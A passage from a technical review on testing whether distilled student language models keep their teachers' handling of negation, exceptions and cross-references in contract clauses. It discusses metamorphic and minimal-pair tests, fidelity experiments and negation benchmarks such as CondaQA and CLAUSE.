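All the measures so far use the test questions unchanged. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, checks whether outputs relate to one another as expected, which is useful when nobody knows the right output in advance. Usually the tester edits an input and predicts how the edit should affect the output. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025) reviewed 45 papers that apply the method to models of computer code and found no standard set of measures.

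Panichella (2025), in *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, tested small models distilled from CodeBERT, which has 125 million parameters. Panichella used ChatGPT-3.5 to replace the names of functions and their inputs with synonyms, which does not affect what a program does, and counted how often each model changed its prediction. In clone detection, which asks whether two pieces of code are equivalent, the 499-megabyte teacher changed 32 of 4,000 predictions and a 3-megabyte student changed 172. In predicting security vulnerabilities, the difference was much smaller, with the teacher changing 406 of 2,732 predictions and the student 449.

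Panichella also showed that developers can reduce this loss with MORPH, a new distillation method that uses renamed code both to train students and to choose between designs. In clone detection, its 3-megabyte students changed a median of 34.5 predictions, and a 6-megabyte student changed 20, which was fewer than the teacher changed.

One renaming per program is a mild test. Awal and colleagues used attack programs that try many alternative names and keep those that mislead the model. The largest drop in a student's performance was 285% greater than its teacher's. Students were usually easier to mislead than their teachers, but in clone detection some resisted particular attacks better. MORPH's training did not reliably protect students against these attacks. For one teacher and task, its students were less robust than those of AVATAR, an older method that does not train on renamed code.

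### MetaCompress

Awal and colleagues built a second test, MetaCompress, that compares teacher and student on identical, unedited inputs. It checks four relations:

1. Both models give the same answer.
2. The KL divergence from teacher to student is at most 0.5.
3. Where the teacher's confidence is at least 90%, the student gives the same answer with at least 90% confidence.
4. Both models are equally accurate within each band of the teacher's confidence. The score is the average difference across bands.

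The researchers applied it to student models distilled from CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT by three methods (Compressor, AVATAR and MORPH). GraphCodeBERT is related to CodeBERT but also uses information about how data moves through a program.

| Result | Clone detection | Vulnerability prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' accuracy | 96.5–96.7% | 60.8–61.7% |
| Students' accuracy | 93.1–96.3% | 59.2–60.6% |
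| Different answer | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| KL divergence above 0.5 | 3–13% | up to 31% |
| Confident teacher not matched | 3–4% | 43–62% (GraphCodeBERT only) |
| Average accuracy difference by confidence band | 0.2–6.3 points | 1.6–14.3 points |

In vulnerability prediction, distillation lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 points but changed about a third of the answers. This is the clearest published example of a loss in distilled code models that the accuracy score doesn't show. However, two yes-or-no models with accuracies of 61.7% and 59.2% would disagree on 48% of inputs if their errors were unrelated. The students disagreed with their teachers less often than that, so they had learned some of the teachers' particular judgements. Many of the disagreements were also probably improvements, since the teachers were wrong on nearly 40% of inputs.

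The 62% figure is also easy to misread because it includes cases where the student gave the same answer as the teacher but with less than 90% confidence, and it covers only inputs on which the teacher was confident. The limit on KL divergence, however, is lenient because it allows a student's confidence to fall to 58% when the teacher's is 99%.

MetaCompress takes little extra work to run, because developers normally collect the outputs of both models. It could be applied to yes-or-no legal questions unchanged. Awal and colleagues suggest that a violation rate below 10% may be acceptable for non-critical uses. The invented student with 96.1% agreement would easily meet that standard on the first relation, even though its answers differ from its teacher's on 40% of the exceptions. The results of the four checks therefore need to be split by type, like those of any other measure.

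### A minimal-pair test for the confidentiality clause

A model that ignored the clause would pass every renaming test, because its answers would never change. To test whether a model uses a qualifier, an evaluator has to change the qualifier and see whether the answer changes. The CLAUSE benchmark does this with altered contracts, and a negation sensitivity metric does something similar for "not".

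A minimal pair is two texts that differ by one small edit and have different answers to the same question. These pairs use the clause introduced at the start, in which 9.1 allows disclosure to "professional advisers bound by written duties of confidence" and 9.2 requires notice "before any disclosure".

| Edit | Question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 9.1, replace "professional advisers" with "insurers" | After giving notice, may the recipient show the file to an accountant who has signed a confidentiality undertaking? | Yes | No |
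| In 9.1, delete "written" | After giving notice, may it show the file to an accountant whose only duty of confidence is a binding promise made by telephone? | No | Yes |
| In 9.2, replace "before" with "within 30 days after" | May it show the file to the accountant who signed, and give notice a week later? | No | Yes |
| Control: replace "Recipient" with "Receiving Party" throughout | Any of the above | As above | No change |

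The third edit changes Section 9.2, the provision that the cross-reference points to, because two more obvious edits would not work. Deleting the whole exception would leave a ban that is "subject to Section 9.2", which some readers would take to allow disclosure after notice. Deleting "subject to Section 9.2" would change nothing, because 9.2 covers any disclosure whether or not 9.1 mentions it. To make the test harder, the tester can move 9.2 many pages away from 9.1.

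A model earns a point only if it answers both halves of a pair correctly:

pair score = (1/m) Σᵢ 1[M(xᵢ) = yᵢ and M(xᵢ′) = yᵢ′]

Here m is the number of pairs, and x′ and y′ are the edited text and its correct answer. A model that overlooks the edited words gives the same answer twice, so it gets 50% of the single questions right but scores zero on pairs. Random guessing scores 25% on pairs. Pair scoring also detects models that answer from the question alone, as some models do. *Sirius-Tiamat* cites Azizi and colleagues' finding that deleting the definitions of all the answer options barely changed a decision model's accuracy.

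The control pairs have a separate score, the share on which the answer changes. A student that often changes its answer when given a new party name is unstable, and some of its successes on the real pairs may be luck. Wang also recommends that tests for high-risk fields include cases with incomplete context. Here the tester could remove the text of 9.2 and check whether the student says it can't answer the third question.

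Teacher and student take the same test, so the comparison between them should be paired as well. Suppose there are 200 pairs (invented numbers again):

| | Student passes | Student fails |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher passes | 138 | 32 |
| Teacher fails | 12 | 18 |

The teacher's score is 85% and the student's is 75%. McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which one model passes and the other fails:

χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (32 − 12)²/(32 + 12) = 9.1

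If the models were equally good, a value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so this difference is unlikely to be chance. With 50 pairs and the same 10-point gap, b and c might be 8 and 3, which would give an inconclusive value of 2.3. For someone replacing the teacher with the student, the most relevant figure in the table is the share of pairs the teacher passed that the student failed, which is 32 of 170, or 19%.

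### Separating distillation from small size

To separate the two effects, the test needs two more models of the same size and design as the student. One has no training on the legal task. The other has ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions the student learned from the teacher, but with correct answers written by people. The pair scores below are invented.

| Model | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
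| Teacher | 85% | 85% |
| Distilled student | 75% | 75% |
| Same size, fine-tuned on human answers | 74% | 83% |
| Same size, no legal training | 40% | 40% |

In case A, distillation works as well as ordinary training, and the missing 10 points come from the model's small size or the choice of training questions. In case B, a small model can learn most of the distinctions, and the student has lost 8 points by learning from the teacher instead of through ordinary training. Comparing these results with the untrained model's score shows how much each kind of training contributed. If the untrained model already scored 75%, distillation would have added nothing.

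*An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks* (2025) compared distilled models with fine-tuned ones at five sizes, from 0.6 million to 124 million parameters. The distilled models generally did better, which is closer to case A. But the study measured overall performance on code, so the result might differ for exceptions in contracts.

A developer who wants to judge a distillation method, and not just one finished model, should also train several students and report the range of their scores. Cui and Pei found that students distilled from the same teacher can vary considerably because of randomness in the teacher's output and in the student's starting weights. McNemar's test doesn't measure this variation, since it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

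### Labels, model judges and lawyers

Pair scores are sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, independently of each other, a perfect model passes only about 90% of pairs (0.95 × 0.95). Legal answers are also more open to argument than they look. The telephone question originally asked about any accountant who had promised secrecy by phone. A lawyer might object that accountants often have written duties of confidence under an engagement letter or a professional code, which would make the answer "yes". The table's version avoids this by stating that the promise is the accountant's only duty.

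Panichella could use a parser, a program that checks grammar, to confirm that renamed code was still well formed, and also inspected a sample by hand. No such program can confirm that an edited contract has the intended legal effect, so two lawyers should independently answer the questions for every pair, without seeing the models' answers. Questions they still disagree on after discussion should go in a separate group, where the right answer may be that the clause is ambiguous.

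If the budget covers a second review of only some pairs, the most useful to review are those on which teacher and student differ, 44 in the example. A wrong label on one of these pairs makes a loss count as a gain, or the reverse. The lawyers should also check a random sample of the other pairs, since reviewing only the differences would miss any mistake in the answer key that both models also make.

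Yes-or-no questions need no judge beyond the answer key. For free text, developers often ask a large model to grade the output, and Dutta and colleagues' experience with this is a warning. GPT-4 graded answers from compressed models in a set of 80 two-part conversations. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, a 4-bit version scored about 0.4 points lower than the original on a ten-point scale. One compressed version of the 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.35 points higher than its original, which the researchers put down to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could hide or imitate a real loss. When they read the 70-billion-parameter model's answers themselves, they found clear failures that the average score barely reflected, such as false physics and ignored instructions. (They describe their own reading as subjective.)

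A general quality grade is therefore a poor way to find a missing qualifier. A narrower question, such as whether the answer says the duty of confidence must be in writing, is easier for a model to judge and for a lawyer to verify. The teacher should not be the judge, because it may accept its own mistakes when the student repeats them. Before relying on any other model, the tester can give it pairs of answers that differ only in a qualifier and compare its assessments with the lawyers'.

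## Experiments on how closely students follow their teachers

A student may fail to match its teacher because it has too few parameters or because its training inputs cover too little. Stanton and colleagues tested both explanations on image classifiers in 2021 and found that neither accounted for much of the gap. The main problem was that training failed to find parameters that matched the teacher closely, even when the student could have matched it exactly.

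### Image classifiers with enough capacity

The researchers started with an easy case, in which the teacher had learned handwritten digits from only 200 images and recognised about 85% of new ones. They trained a student of the same design on the teacher's answers to a far larger set of images. The student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of the test images, so it had copied nearly all of the teacher's mistakes.

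Photographs in 100 categories were harder. Student and teacher again had the same design, but they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test photographs, even with the largest training set. The researchers then looked for the cause. (Their experiments used different networks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

| Possible cause | What they changed | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
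| Student too small | Doubled its number of layers | Rose by 2 to 3 points |
| Too little variety in the images | Blended pairs of photographs | 86%, against 84.5% with only small crops and flips |
| Teacher had already seen the images | Added photographs it had not trained on | About 85% at best |
| Training too short | 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 | 83.3% instead of 79.0%, on the training images |

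Even the 86% is flattering, because students distilled from a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as often.

The last row matters most, since a student that can't match its teacher on the training images is unlikely to match it on new ones. To test whether a closer match was possible, the researchers mixed some of the trained teacher's weights into the student's random starting weights. With 25% of the teacher's weights, the student still ended up a poor copy, but with 37.5%, agreement on the training images came close to 100%. A nearly perfect student therefore existed, but training didn't reach it when the starting weights were too far from the teacher's.

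This adds a third possible explanation for why a student model gets exceptions wrong even on legal clauses it has trained on. The model may have enough parameters and enough examples but still improve little with longer training. However, language-model students usually start from weights that already encode a good deal of language, so the problem may be less severe for them than for networks that start from random weights.

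Stanton and colleagues also ran a small test on text, in which a teacher and a student model labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The teacher was right on 79.4% of reviews and the student on 80.4%, and they agreed on 86.5%. Because there were only two labels, exactly one model was right whenever they disagreed. The student alone was right on 7.3% of reviews, and the teacher alone on 6.3%.

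### Small language models on 19 tests

Ramesh and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on two families of language models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3. Their students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and their largest teacher had 14 billion. Of the 19 tests, six covered mathematics, eight covered common-sense reasoning and five covered following instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned each student without its teacher, to separate the effects of distillation from those of small size. In mathematics, even these students learned partly from another model, because ChatGPT had written the worked solutions in the training data.

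Distillation helped the smallest students most. The best 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 63.2% in mathematics, compared with 52.8% without a teacher. At 7 billion parameters, the best result was 78.0%, compared with 77.8% without a teacher. The best student was chosen from nine attempts at the smallest size and three at the largest. Averaged over all attempts, distillation raised the smallest student's score by 6.6 points and lowered the largest student's by 0.1.

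Some large failures do not show in the averages. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 11.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings to a passage, although the same model scored 81.9% without a teacher. On the other seven common-sense tests, the student averaged 1.4 points higher than the undistilled model. Random guessing on HellaSwag would score about 25%, and a result this far below chance suggests that the student often failed to give an answer in the required form. When the researchers distilled the same student by the same method from a larger teacher, it scored 86.6%.

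Agreement with the teacher depended heavily on the test. After distillation from the 14-billion-parameter teacher, the smallest Qwen student gave the same answer as the teacher on 82% of simple addition and subtraction problems, up from 71% without a teacher. Agreement rose from 74% to 85% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems. It was only 35% after distillation on GSM8K, a harder set of school problems, where the student's accuracy was similar, at 28% to 36% depending on the method. A student that miscalculates will rarely match the teacher's number by chance, so low agreement here mostly reflects failed calculations. But a student that doesn't understand a contract clause will still agree with its teacher on about half of yes-or-no questions about it.

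### Training on the student's own text

One of the three methods in the experiment was on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects text that the student generates. This addresses a weakness of training on the teacher's text, where the student is trained to continue sentences that the teacher began. In use, the student has to continue its own sentences, including ones the teacher would never have written.

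Suppose a student summarising the confidentiality clause begins, "Advisers may see the file". The teacher would have begun differently, so its text doesn't show the student how to continue from there. In on-policy distillation, the teacher computes next-token probabilities for the student's own text. If it assigns a much higher probability to "if" than to a full stop, the student learns to add the condition.

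Generalized Knowledge Distillation, the version that Ramesh and colleagues used, combines both kinds of text:

loss = (1 − λ) × divergence on fixed texts + λ × divergence on the student's texts

The fixed texts come from people or from the teacher. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to these texts and to text generated during training. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the teacher and the student each with a mixture of the two, and so lies between forward and reverse KL divergence. The method takes a lot of compute because the teacher has to process new text throughout training, and it also requires the teacher's probabilities.

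In all nine pairings of Qwen models, the on-policy student scored 0.7 to 4.2 points higher in mathematics than the student trained only on the teacher's text. Students trained with reverse KL divergence scored higher still in all nine. The statistical test that found no significant difference between the methods in mathematics doesn't account for this consistent order, because it doesn't compare the methods within each pairing. The smallest Llama student, however, did best with on-policy training.

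These results don't show how much the student gains from training on its own text. Both of the better methods also use the teacher's probabilities, which sequence-level distillation discards, and that alone could explain their advantage. Isolating the effect of the student's own text would require keeping the divergence the same and changing only the source of the training text.

### BLEU as a measure of reasoning

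Ramesh and colleagues also compared the teacher's worked solutions with the student's using BLEU, which measures how many runs of words two texts share. Distillation raised the BLEU score modestly, for example from 47% to 51% on GSM8K for the smallest Qwen student. Across students, however, the score had almost no relation to performance. The correlations in mathematics ranged from −0.25 to 0.01, and none was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that distillation can improve a student's answers without preserving the teacher's reasoning.

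BLEU can't support that conclusion, as three of the paper's examples show. In the first, Randy has 37 blocks and uses 33 for a tower and 13 for a house. The question is how many more blocks he used for the tower than for the house. The teacher subtracts 13 from 33 and answers 20, while the student subtracts 13 from 37 and answers 24. Their solutions still score 0.77 for similarity. In the second, the student miscalculates 28 × 4 as 56, and the similarity is 0.79. In the third, both models subtract 185 from 310 and get the right answer, but the teacher sets up an equation first and the similarity is only 0.13.

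The researchers describe the steps in the first example as valid apart from the wrong number, but choosing the right number from the question was most of the task. A student model working on a contract would make the same kind of mistake if it applied a 60-day notice period instead of the correct 30 days, and its explanation could closely resemble the teacher's.

As a check, the researchers compared BLEU with the cosine similarity of embeddings and found a correlation of 0.97, so the two measures rank solutions in much the same way. But either could still miss a wrong step, and finding out whether reasoning survives distillation would require checking the steps themselves.

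### Why another study found that fidelity helps

Ramesh and colleagues summarize agreement and performance as unrelated in mathematics, but two of the six tests showed significant negative correlations (−0.63 on MultiArith and −0.37 on SVAMP, a set of altered word problems). They take the results to mean that effective students depart from their teachers. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* found a positive correlation instead.

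The two studies make different comparisons. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* trained students in pairs with the same design and share of the data, one on the teacher's probabilities and the other on correct labels. It then compared the gain in accuracy within each pair with the rise in agreement with the teacher. Ramesh and colleagues pooled students of different sizes. They label the second variable in their table "student performance", but probably mean the gain from distillation, because they also use that label for a variable that falls as students get larger, whereas raw scores rose with size.

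An invented example shows how this could reverse the result.

| Student | Agreement without the teacher | Agreement after distillation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| Large | 88% | 90% | 2 points |

The large student agrees more with the teacher after distillation and gains less, so the correlation between the last two columns is negative. But each student's gain is as large as its rise in agreement. If Ramesh and colleagues' data follow this pattern, their correlations are negative because large students had less to learn, and are no reason to prefer a student that departs from its teacher.

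Another of their tests also shows that the content of the teacher's signal matters, even if agreement doesn't predict which student will gain most. When they added strong random noise to the teacher's logits, one small student's mathematics score fell from 55.9% to 5.9%.

The amount of training data also matters. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, a student with a tenth of the photographs scored 35% when it learned from labels and 61% when it learned from the teacher. With all the photographs, the teacher's advantage was about two points. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the teacher's probabilities with its top answers. When labels are scarce, a student learns much of what it can do from a good teacher, so it is usually right when it agrees with the teacher.

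This is encouraging for legal work, where expert labels are expensive, but the finding about agreement comes from image classifiers that had the same design as their teachers. The researchers also warn that they did not tune training for every network in some of their fidelity experiments. Distillation made the image classifiers' internal features more like the teacher's, but it often made the language models' features less like the teacher's than training on ordinary text did.

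### Differences between students of the same teacher

Cui and Pei found that students of the same teacher vary, which matters to a developer who trains only one. Their language-model experiments used two models from 2019, with GPT-2 as the teacher and DistilGPT2, a smaller version, as the student. The models answered biomedical questions in free text.

Small random changes to the students' starting weights made their answers less like the teacher's and less like one another's. Twenty students trained from the same starting weights on the same teacher answers turned out almost alike. A firm that retrains its student from different starting weights should therefore retest it on exceptions.

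The evidence on whether students are less varied than their teachers is mixed. In one experiment, ten students trained on single sampled answers gave a noticeably narrower range of responses than GPT-2 did. In another, with 20 students, the range was slightly wider than the teacher's, a difference Cui and Pei call negligible. The paper's general claim that training on one response suppresses variety is based on the first result and a mathematical argument, but the second result limits how far the claim applies.

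Training on five sampled answers per question instead of one raised the students' similarity to the correct answers from 0.319 to 0.353, on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. If a teacher adds "if" to a permission 45% of the time, one sample has a 45% chance of including the condition, while five samples have a 95% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.55⁵). The extra samples take more teacher time, but the method needs only text, so it also works with closed models. The experiment doesn't show whether the students kept the conditions, because cosine similarity barely changes when a condition is missing.

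### Which examples compression affects most

A student's overall agreement with its teacher may be a poor guide to its agreement on exceptions, because compression may cause more errors on some inputs than on others. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that pruning has this uneven effect on image classifiers. It compared pruned networks with unpruned ones and collected the images on which the two groups disagreed most. People also found these images harder to classify. Pruning did the most damage on infrequent kinds of image and made the networks more sensitive to corrupted and unusual pictures.

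Heavy pruning affected different kinds of image far more unequally than the forms of quantization the study tested did. Distillation could differ from both, because a student has to learn the rare cases from scratch.

An exception in a contract can be rare in content even if its wording is common. The word "except" will appear thousands of times in a student's training data, while an exception for disclosures to a reinsurer's auditor may appear only once. The pruning results are more relevant to exceptions with rare content. They give less reason to expect a student to overlook familiar ones, such as an exception for disclosures that the law requires.

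A developer could easily adapt the method by training several students, collecting the clauses on which most of them disagree with the teacher, and asking lawyers whether exceptions are more common in those clauses than in the rest of the test.

### What carries over to legal text

SVAMP is the closest thing to a qualifier test in these experiments. It varies simple arithmetic questions to test whether a model responds to what the question asks and copes with changes in structure. Ramesh and colleagues' results for Qwen students distilled with reverse divergence from the 14-billion-parameter teacher show how performance on SVAMP compares with performance on MultiArith.

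| Model | SVAMP without a teacher | SVAMP distilled | MultiArith without a teacher | MultiArith distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 41.9% | 53.8% | 76.2% | 87.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.6% | 73.1% | 89.8% | 96.5% |
| 3 billion | 71.8% | 79.7% | 92.7% | 97.0% |
| 7 billion | 80.2% | 82.5% | 96.8% | 97.2% |
| Teacher | 82.3% | – | 96.2% | – |

The smallest student was 9 points behind its teacher on MultiArith but 28.5 points behind on SVAMP, which tests altered questions. Someone who chose it for its MultiArith score would have badly overestimated how well it handles such questions. But at every size, the distilled student did better on SVAMP than the same model without a teacher. The gap therefore seems to come from the student's small size, and distillation narrowed it. If the same is true of legal exceptions, replacing distillation with ordinary fine-tuning would widen the gap,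 and using a larger student would be a better way to narrow it.

The SVAMP result may well not carry over to legal text. SVAMP's alterations are not legal qualifiers, and the benchmark scores each question separately, so a model can get one version right and miss the variation. On BoolQ, whose yes-or-no questions are closer in form to many questions about contracts, the gain from distillation was not statistically significant.

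The experiments provide even less evidence about cross-references. Ramesh and colleagues limited training texts to 256 tokens, and Stanton and colleagues cut their film reviews to 100. Sections 9.1 and 9.2 of the confidentiality agreement would fit together within either limit only if they were next to each other. A student that interprets both correctly on one page might still miss 9.2 when forty pages separate them.

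## Tests of negation, exceptions and altered clauses in language models

Adding "not" is the simplest way to reverse a sentence's meaning, and researchers have tested it far more often than "except" or "unless". Most of these tests use ready-made models and don't compare a teacher with its student, so they can't show how distillation affected the models. They can show where language models are weak, and sometimes whether small ones are weaker.

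### What happens to "not" inside a model

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six models of about 7 billion parameters 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One pair was "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The researchers picked one right answer for each version, here "frog" and "dog", and compared the logits that the model gave to the two words:

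d(prompt) = logit of "dog" − logit of "frog"

The model gets the negated version right if d is above zero. The paper adds a more lenient measure:

sensitivity = share of pairs for which d(negated prompt) > d(plain prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −6 for the plain prompt, so the model gives "frog" about 400 times the probability of "dog". Adding "not" raises d to −1, which makes "frog" only 2.7 times as likely. The model still answers "frog", which is wrong, but it counts as sensitive because the negation changed its probabilities.

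| Model | Plain prompts right | Negated prompts right | Sensitivity | Negated prompts right, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

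These models nearly always shifted in the right direction, but not far enough. A model guessing between two words would also score about 50%, but its sensitivity would be about 50% too.

The last column comes from an experiment on the cause. Attention is the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. In Llama 3.1 and Mistral, attention in the middle layers raised words that fitted the negated description, such as "solid" for "not gas". Attention in somewhat later layers worked against this by raising the word that usually goes with the topic, such as "frog" with "amphibian". Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models when the researchers switched off attention from a middle or late layer onwards. (They picked the best layer for each model on the same prompts, which flatters the gain slightly.)

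These models therefore contained the information but often did not use it. A student with no internal trace of "not" probably needs more parameters, while one that has the trace but does not use it may only need better training. This finding also suggests another use for soft targets, since the teacher's probabilities would expose a student to the effect of "not" even when the teacher still outputs "frog".

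However, sensitivity is a lenient measure, because even the smallest shift counts. Even with late attention turned off, about a third of the answers were wrong. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test models as small as the half-billion-parameter students described earlier, which may not have the trace at all.

### Negation errors in models of different sizes

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models questions like "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" For the questions each model had answered correctly, they counted how often its answer changed when the question was negated. Three of the models are from Google's Gemma 3 family.

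| Model | Plain questions right | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 32.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 44.8% | 62.6% |

Larger models clearly did better on average, though on one of the six question sets the smallest model changed its answer more often than the middle one (66% against 50%). Size was not the only factor. Two recent commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, changed fewer of their answers than the largest Gemma did (60% and 48%, respectively).

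When a prompt was negated, models were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been confident in it. Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that models handle negation by suppressing the original answer and promoting a default alternative such as "Paris", and that the suppression fails if the original answer has too much support. Zhou and colleagues also found suppression, but concluded that models rely more on building up the negated idea. If exceptions work similarly, an "except" might be least likely to change the answer of a student model trained on thousands of confidentiality clauses with the answer "no". No one seems to have tested this. Contract questions also differ from general-knowledge questions because the text that should decide the answer is in the prompt.

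*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues of three older models or model families, GPT-neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT. In that study, larger models were no better at noticing negation and sometimes worse, and only training to follow instructions reduced the problem.

Answering CondaQA's 14,182 questions about Wikipedia passages is closer to reading a contract. The passages contain over 200 negation cues, including "instead of" and "a lack of". Each passage comes in three edited versions: one paraphrases the negated sentence, one changes what the negation applies to, and one removes the negation. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) lists results for three sizes of UnifiedQA-v2, a question-answering model.

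| Measure | 220 million parameters | 770 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions right | 58.0% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| Right on original and paraphrase | 54.6% | 64.0% | 72.8% |
| Right on original and changed scope | 30.4% | 43.7% | 55.7% |
| Right on original and removed negation | 33.0% | 46.5% | 57.2% |
| Right on all four versions | 17.5% | 30.2% | 42.2% |

The smallest model's accuracy is 79% of the largest model's, but its score on pairs with a changed scope is only 55% of the largest model's. This larger gap is a concern for legal qualifiers, but much of it arises because a model must answer both halves of a pair correctly. Two models with accuracies of 58.0% and 73.3% and unrelated errors would do so 34% and 54% of the time, which is close to the scores in the table. The small model's single-question accuracy can therefore understate how often it will fail someone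 who changes a clause, even if it has no special problem with scope.

### Training against negation errors

Rezaei and Blanco also showed that training can help more than increasing a model's size. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia and used simple grammatical rules to reverse the meaning of the second. For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" might be followed by the original "It didn't display any images" or the altered "It displayed some images". The model had to predict whether the second sentence really came next, a task that needs no human labels.

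The researchers then fine-tuned the models on CondaQA in the usual way. RoBERTa-base, a text-reading model from 2019 with 125 million parameters, answered 17.6% of questions correctly for all four versions of a passage, up from 2.4%. RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters, rose from 29.6% to 34.0%, which put it ahead of the 770-million-parameter UnifiedQA model. BERT-base, which is smaller than both RoBERTa models, rose only from 3.4% to 3.6%.

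The extra task barely changed the models' recall of facts. But when the researchers combined it with another task, predicting whether the next sentence would contain a negation, RoBERTa-large's score on one test of facts fell from 15.5% to 3.7%.

In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write the training sentences. For each of 31,000 original sentences, GPT-3.5 wrote four negated versions and two hedged ones, which used phrases such as "probably" or "not entirely clear". Smaller models then learned to treat the hedged versions as similar to the original and the negated ones as different. This method is close to sequence-level distillation, except that the smaller models learned to compare the sentences rather than write them.

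| Test | MPNet before | MPNet after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking documents for two contrasting queries (chance 25%) | 8.1% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 78.1% |
| Queries with exclusions such as "apart from" (chance 50%) | 69.3% | 73.1% | 91.7% | 93.4% |
| General document retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 | – | – |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | – | – | 75.4% | 67.1% |

MPNet is a small model that turns text into embeddings for searching, so a firm might use it to find clauses for a larger model to read. It originally scored 8.1%, far below chance, because it tended to rank the same document first for both queries. The training largely fixed this but made the model worse at ordinary searches.

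Llama's score in mathematics fell by more than eight points, which matters for contract work because it often involves calculating dates and amounts. In most of the errors that Truong and colleagues examined, the model had set up the right equation and then miscalculated. Yoon and colleagues report less damage to general abilities from a method that applies stronger corrections when the model was more confident in its original answer.

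A lawyer might object to treating a hedged sentence as similar to the unhedged original. "The supplier shall deliver by Friday" and "the supplier shall use reasonable efforts to deliver by Friday" create different duties. Training data for legal models would have to distinguish between them.

### "Unless", "except" and "notwithstanding"

An exception is harder to process than a "not" because it reverses a rule only in some cases. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026), which presents a method for turning statutes into decision trees, makes this explicit by writing the exception into both branches. If T stands for "the recipient is disclosing to an adviser bound by written duties of confidence", the confidentiality clause becomes:

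- General rule: if not T, the recipient may not disclose.
- Exception: if T, the recipient may disclose, subject to Section 9.2.

According to the paper, free-form methods often treat the exception as optional. The resulting code then omits the "if not T" condition and applies the general rule to everyone, with nothing to show the omission. Statutes can also nest exceptions, so that an exception to the exception restores the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) builds test scenarios from such chains in the British Nationality Act 1981.

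Even one exception can involve two negations. In a test item from *LOGicalThought* (2025), based on US tax law, a provision applies to Bob "unless Alice was not blind in 2017". The provision therefore applies only if she was blind, and a model that overlooks either "unless" or "not" gets the opposite result.

*RuleWeaver* (2026), which tested 11 models on scenarios governed by rules, includes an example of this kind of reversal. An exception should not have applied because the scenario contained only an email promising a future draft. The model found the relevant fact but reversed the exception and reached the opposite legal consequence. This single example doesn't show how often the error occurs, but it resembles Zhou and colleagues' result in that the model had the information and used it wrongly.

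*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) tested what 17 models could infer about invented things from the connectives in a sentence. The models were notably weak on concession ("although" or, often in contracts, "notwithstanding"). They did better on contingency (causes and conditions), where 13 of the 17 scored at least five points above chance on both types tested, though only one exceeded 75% on both. If this carries over to contracts, a student model might handle "if" well and still miss "notwithstanding Section 5", so the latter deserves its own group of test questions.

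### Altered contracts in CLAUSE

Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, tested models on real contracts with deliberately planted flaws. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, made 23,955 alterations in about 7,500 contract files. Half of the categories contradict another part of the contract, and the others contradict outside law. Each half has the same five types:

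- **Ambiguity** makes clear wording vague.
- **Omission** removes a necessary term, as when "written" disappears from a clause.
- **Misaligned terminology** uses a defined term inconsistently.
- **Structural flaws** disrupt the contract's organisation, including its cross-references.
- **Inconsistency** gives two sections that cannot both hold.

In the simplest task, four models had to detect whether a document contained any discrepancy. For contradictions within commercial contracts, the table gives the share of altered documents that each model flagged and, after the slash, its accuracy on all documents.

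| Type | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 51% / 35% | 80% / 53% | 92% / 48% | 72% / 41% |
| Omission | 49% / 34% | 72% / 49% | 96% / 50% | 68% / 39% |
| Misaligned terminology | 47% / 32% | 74% / 50% | 91% / 48% | 69% / 40% |
| Structural flaws | 53% / 36% | 83% / 55% | 92% / 48% | 68% / 40% |
| Inconsistency | 52% / 35% | 81% / 53% | 90% / 47% | 69% / 40% |

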